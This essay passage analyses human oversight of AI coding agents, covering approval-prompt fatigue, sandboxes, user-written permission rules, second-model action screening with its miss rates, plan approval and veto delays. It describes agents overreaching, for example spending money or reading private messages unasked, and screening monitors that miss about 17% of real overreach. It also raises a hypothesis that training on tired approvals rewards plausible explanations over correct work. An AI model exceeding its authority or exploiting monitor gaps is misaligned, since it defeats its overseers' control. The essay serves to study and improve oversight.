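The effect of mandatory senior sign-off probably depends on which code it covers. Suppose an agent saves a developer 40 minutes on a change, worth $60, and a senior engineer must then spend 20 minutes approving it, worth $50. If the rule applies only to AI-written code, the team's gain from using the agent falls to $10, and a short delay could eliminate it. If the rule applies to all code, the team pays the $50 either way and still gains $60 by using the agent. A general rule does little to discourage developers from using an agent on any single change, though it limits how many changes the team can merge. A special rule for AI-written code makes sense only if that code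 is riskier or the author understands it less well.

Oversight can also make people more willing to adopt agents. In the forecasting experiments, people were much more likely to use an algorithm if they could adjust its results slightly. A manager who can stop an agent or reject its work may agree to a trial that she would otherwise refuse. The closest evidence from a real company is Meta's gradual expansion of RADAR. RADAR merged changes from an automated source only after that source had gone 60 days without causing an incident, with few reverts and few rejections by people. Sources with established records could qualify for looser risk limits and higher quotas, up to 2,000 changes a day. Meta could also pause any source that caused trouble.

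These safeguards probably helped Meta to expand RADAR, because they gave it a record to rely on and a way to stop. But Adams and colleagues didn't compare teams that had the safeguards with teams that lacked them, or ask managers what had persuaded them. Meta had a strong reason to expand RADAR anyway, since some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

None of these studies compares similar firms with stricter and looser approval rules, so the size and direction of any effect on adoption are unknown. A large firm could test this without much risk by requiring senior sign-off on every agent-written change in randomly chosen teams, and only on risky changes in the others. After six months, it could compare how much work each group delegated, how long changes waited and how many incidents they caused. It should also record which teams refused to use agents at the start, because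 a strict rule might encourage those teams to begin while slowing down everyone else.

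## Approval prompts and ways to need fewer of them

Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code users accepted 93% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, the decline in attention when prompts are frequent and nearly all harmless.

### What a high acceptance rate means

Careful people who supervise a good agent also accept nearly everything. In the invoice example, the agent gets 2% of its commands wrong. The developer catches 70% of the wrong commands and mistakenly rejects 1% of the correct ones, so she accepts 97.6% of prompts. If her attention lapsed and she caught only 10% of the errors, three times as many would get through, but her acceptance rate would rise only to 98.8%.

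Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured separately how often people approve good and bad requests. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action accepted 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the overreach. At those rates, if only 2% of the actions had been overreach, they would have accepted 93% of all prompts while still blocking most of the overreach. But the session took only about 11 minutes, and a developer may give less thought to the hundredth prompt of the day.

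*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. People probably understate how careless they are with these requests.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Much of this may be sensible, because many commands aren't worth reading closely. Letting agents read passwords or other sensitive files this way, as 21% often did, is harder to defend. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful with prompts (61% often approved something without close review, compared with 67% of the others). Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either,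 since 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often did so, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Differences in how much they used agents explained little of this gap.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. A field experiment published in 2018 followed 102 American students for three weeks as they installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as the ability to delete their photos, and tested them on the list beforehand. At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

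The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, while a coding agent can produce that many approval prompts in a few minutes. Nothing bad happened to students who ignored a warning, so some may have decided that the danger was exaggerated. A developer whose agent rarely makes mistakes could decide the same. The students' responses partly recovered after a break of a day or more.

In open-source code review, Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of agents' pull requests over time, and that this increase tracked each reviewer's own experience much more closely than the date. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. If agents' code had improved for everyone, the date should have mattered more. Justified trust could still explain the trend as well as inattention could.

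### What inattention does to a check

If the developer's catch rate fell by the same proportion as that of the students who saw unchanging warnings, it would drop from 70% to 44%. If hundreds of prompts lowered it to 10%, reading a $200 command would prevent $0.40 of expected loss instead of $2.80. The review would still cost nearly as much if she interrupted her work and spent two minutes looking at the command without paying attention. She could save time by clicking immediately, but the agent would still have to wait for her.

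The damage is greatest where checks matter most. Suppose that 5 of her 100 daily prompts concern the live database, where a mistake costs $50,000, and the other 95 concern commands where a mistake costs $200. If she sees all 100 and catches 10% of errors, she prevents $538 of expected loss. If she sees only the five and catches 70%, she prevents $3,500. Removing the other 95 checks would therefore prevent more than six times as much loss, and it would also save time. The cost test treats each check separately, so it leaves out how each prompt affects her attention to the others. A prompt that barely passes the test may still be worth removing.

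*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that current agents weaken their supervisors' skills as well as their attention. It builds on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare cases that need human intervention. A developer who has approved an agent's database queries for a year may no longer write queries well enough to notice a bad one.

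The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth explanations over correct work. This is a hypothesis, and much of the evidence on fading skills comes from chatbots, essay writing and older automation. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper's response is that people only have to judge a search result, but they have to authorise an agent's action while keeping track of a plan that is still running. That seems right, and the app experiment suggests people may adapt by paying less attention.

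Its remedies include testing reviewers with planted errors, rotating reviewers between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. These take time, which is easier to justify for changes to a live database than for routine edits. For most routine work, asking for fewer approvals makes more sense.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox lets a developer decide once what the agent can access, instead of approving many actions separately. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The sandbox's limits also work equally well when the developer is tired.

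The 84% comes from a company's count of prompts and doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. Anthropic warns in its documentation that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but doesn't eliminate the risk. An agent that can edit a project can still damage it, and one with network access can leak what it can read. Someone also has to configure the sandbox for each new tool. In May 2026, Anthropic said that it had put most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can reach, and that many of the most surprising security failures had also occurred in this area.

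### Permissions graded by risk

A supervisor can also decide in advance which kinds of action need approval. Developers already make such distinctions informally. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. Claude Code's auto mode makes similar distinctions. It allows the agent to read files without a check, and also to edit files inside the project, because people can review and undo those edits later. A second model screens most other actions.

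Letting users write the rules worked less well in Yan's experiment. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. A second group reviewed only the actions that an AI model had not already approved, and the third reviewed every action.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time spent on permissions |
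|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model screens actions first | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved 67% of the overreach they saw. They would be expected to approve a somewhat higher share than other groups, because their "never" rules had already removed actions they would have refused. But that can't explain why they blocked less overreach in total. Perhaps they relaxed because they had already set rules. Some of them also joined after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

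The categories were also too broad. "Spending money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass nobody had asked for, so neither "allow" nor "never" worked for both. A rule that allowed spending only on items named in the request would have allowed the ride but not the pass. Rules also depend on software that correctly identifies what each tool does. With the AI classifier Yan tested, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

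### A second model that screens actions

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)* described screening by risk as the only approach that promised both few interruptions and high security, but said that no commercial product used it. Claude Code and Cursor, another coding tool, now use it.

In auto mode, as Anthropic described it at its introduction, a fast model first flags anything that might be dangerous. A slower pass then reasons about the flagged actions and decides which to block. The screening model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic tested the system on its employees' real sessions:

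| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but misses more overreach. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It might be higher for subtle problems, because the test included only cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

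Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the system would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks would be false alarms. Reviewing them all would be tiresome, but a blocked agent normally tries a safer approach without involving the user. Even if a person reviewed every block, they would face about 483 prompts instead of 100,000, and about one in six would involve a dangerous action instead of one in 1,000.

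Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all prompts. It says the mode is arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Users can reduce such errors by stating clearly what the agent may and may not do.

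Cursor's screening model can also open files in the project before it decides, which helps when a command's effect depends on a file's contents. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Some business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked. These figures suggest far fewer interruptions, but the paper gives no miss rate, so part of the drop could come from dangerous actions that the model fails to block.

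Independent evidence is limited. Yan cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond the user's authority when requests were deliberately ambiguous. In Yan's own experiment, the screening model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved them 46% of the time, limiting what the screening could prevent.

### Approving a plan

Approving a plan saves prompts and lets a developer correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts work. But a sensible plan can still go wrong in execution. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

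Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem in their second user study. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly, using different summaries of its finished work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so part of the gap may be due to some questions being harder. Still, a plan is persuasive in the same way, and the supervisor sees it before there are any results to compare it with. Plan approval is therefore better for checking whether the agent has understood the goal than for preventing mistakes along the way.

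### A delay for a veto

An email agent could hold each message for ten minutes, then send it unless the user cancels. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it takes none of the user's time when they are happy to let the message go out. Its weakness is that silence counts as approval, even if the user is away and hasn't seen the message.

Suppose a supervisor checks her notifications every half hour and catches 70% of the errors in the messages she reads. With a ten-minute veto period, she sees only a third of the messages in time and catches 23% of all errors. A half-hour period would let her catch 70% but would slow down every message. A veto period suits actions that can wait and whose mistakes are easy to spot. It is a poor choice for a command that could destroy a database, because the agent should not run such a command without an answer.

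Apart from the small drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, there is little direct evidence on veto periods.

### Better information for the supervisor

Some prompts fail because they don't tell people what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, those who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. They may just be more careful, but a list of affected files would give everyone something concrete to check.

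Better summaries after the agent finishes could also replace some prompts, if people notice the errors. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent calculated how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead, and only three of those participants noticed.

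Their third study tested an interface that listed requirements and assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged some answers with this interface and others with the ordinary log.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

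People recognised errors about 15% faster, but the small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which could lead them to give the agent too much freedom. The researchers suspect that rows of green ticks contributed to this confidence. They prepared the summaries by hand, so automatic ones might work less well. For now, better summaries seem useful for saving reviewers' time on reversible work, but they seem a weak reason to remove a check on irreversible work.

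### When the agent should ask

An agent that asks only when the answer matters saves its supervisor's attention for those questions. In 1999, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed that software should choose whichever of acting, asking or doing nothing has the highest expected value. Suppose the invoice agent finds wrong dates in some stored invoices and could correct them too. It doesn't know whether the developer wants this, and answering a question would take $2 worth of her time.

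| The agent's choice | Value if she wants the change | Value if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Make the change | $10 | −$40 |
| Ask | $8 | −$2 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |

If p is the chance that the developer wants the change, making it is worth 50p − 40 dollars on average, and asking first is worth 10p − 2 dollars. The agent should do nothing if p is below 20%, ask if p is between 20% and 95%, and act without asking if p is above 95%. If a backup reduced the loss from an unwanted change to $6, the agent should act without asking once p is above about 67%. Without the backup, if the developer were busy and a question cost her $5, the agent should ask only if p is between 50% and 87.5%.

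The rule works only if the agent estimates p accurately. If it puts p at 96% when the true value is 80%, it will make the change without asking. That is worth nothing on average, while asking would have been worth $6. The rule also treats the cost of a question as fixed, although each unnecessary question makes the supervisor less attentive to the next.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out that Horvitz's approach covers single decisions, whereas an early error in a long task can spoil all the work after it. Suppose an agent takes 30 one-minute steps, each with a 3% chance of error. A check takes a minute and finds any error, and the agent then correctly redoes the work from that point. On average, checking and repeated work take about 12 minutes with one check at the end, 7.5 minutes with three evenly spaced checks, and 31 minutes with a check after every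 step. If the agent erred a tenth as often, a single check at the end would be best.

Zhou and colleagues used a more detailed model of this kind to decide when an agent should pause, and tested it with 48 people who had to find and repair an agent's mistakes. With these pauses, participants finished 13.5% faster than when they could check only at the end, and 81% preferred having the pauses. Agents then failed often on long tasks, so the best number of pauses is probably lower now.

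People's stated preferences are broadly consistent with these models. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted more clarifying questions, and two wanted all the questions in one interruption.

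Developers' guidelines for their models acknowledge that asking questions has drawbacks. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, told models to ask when a user's request was markedly unclear, but by default not to ask when no person was there to answer. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It encourages Claude to keep working productively in the meantime, for example by making choices that people can easily see and reverse. It also says that a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Auto mode handles blocked actions in a similar way. The agent looks for a safer approach that respects the block, and the program stops it and calls the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.
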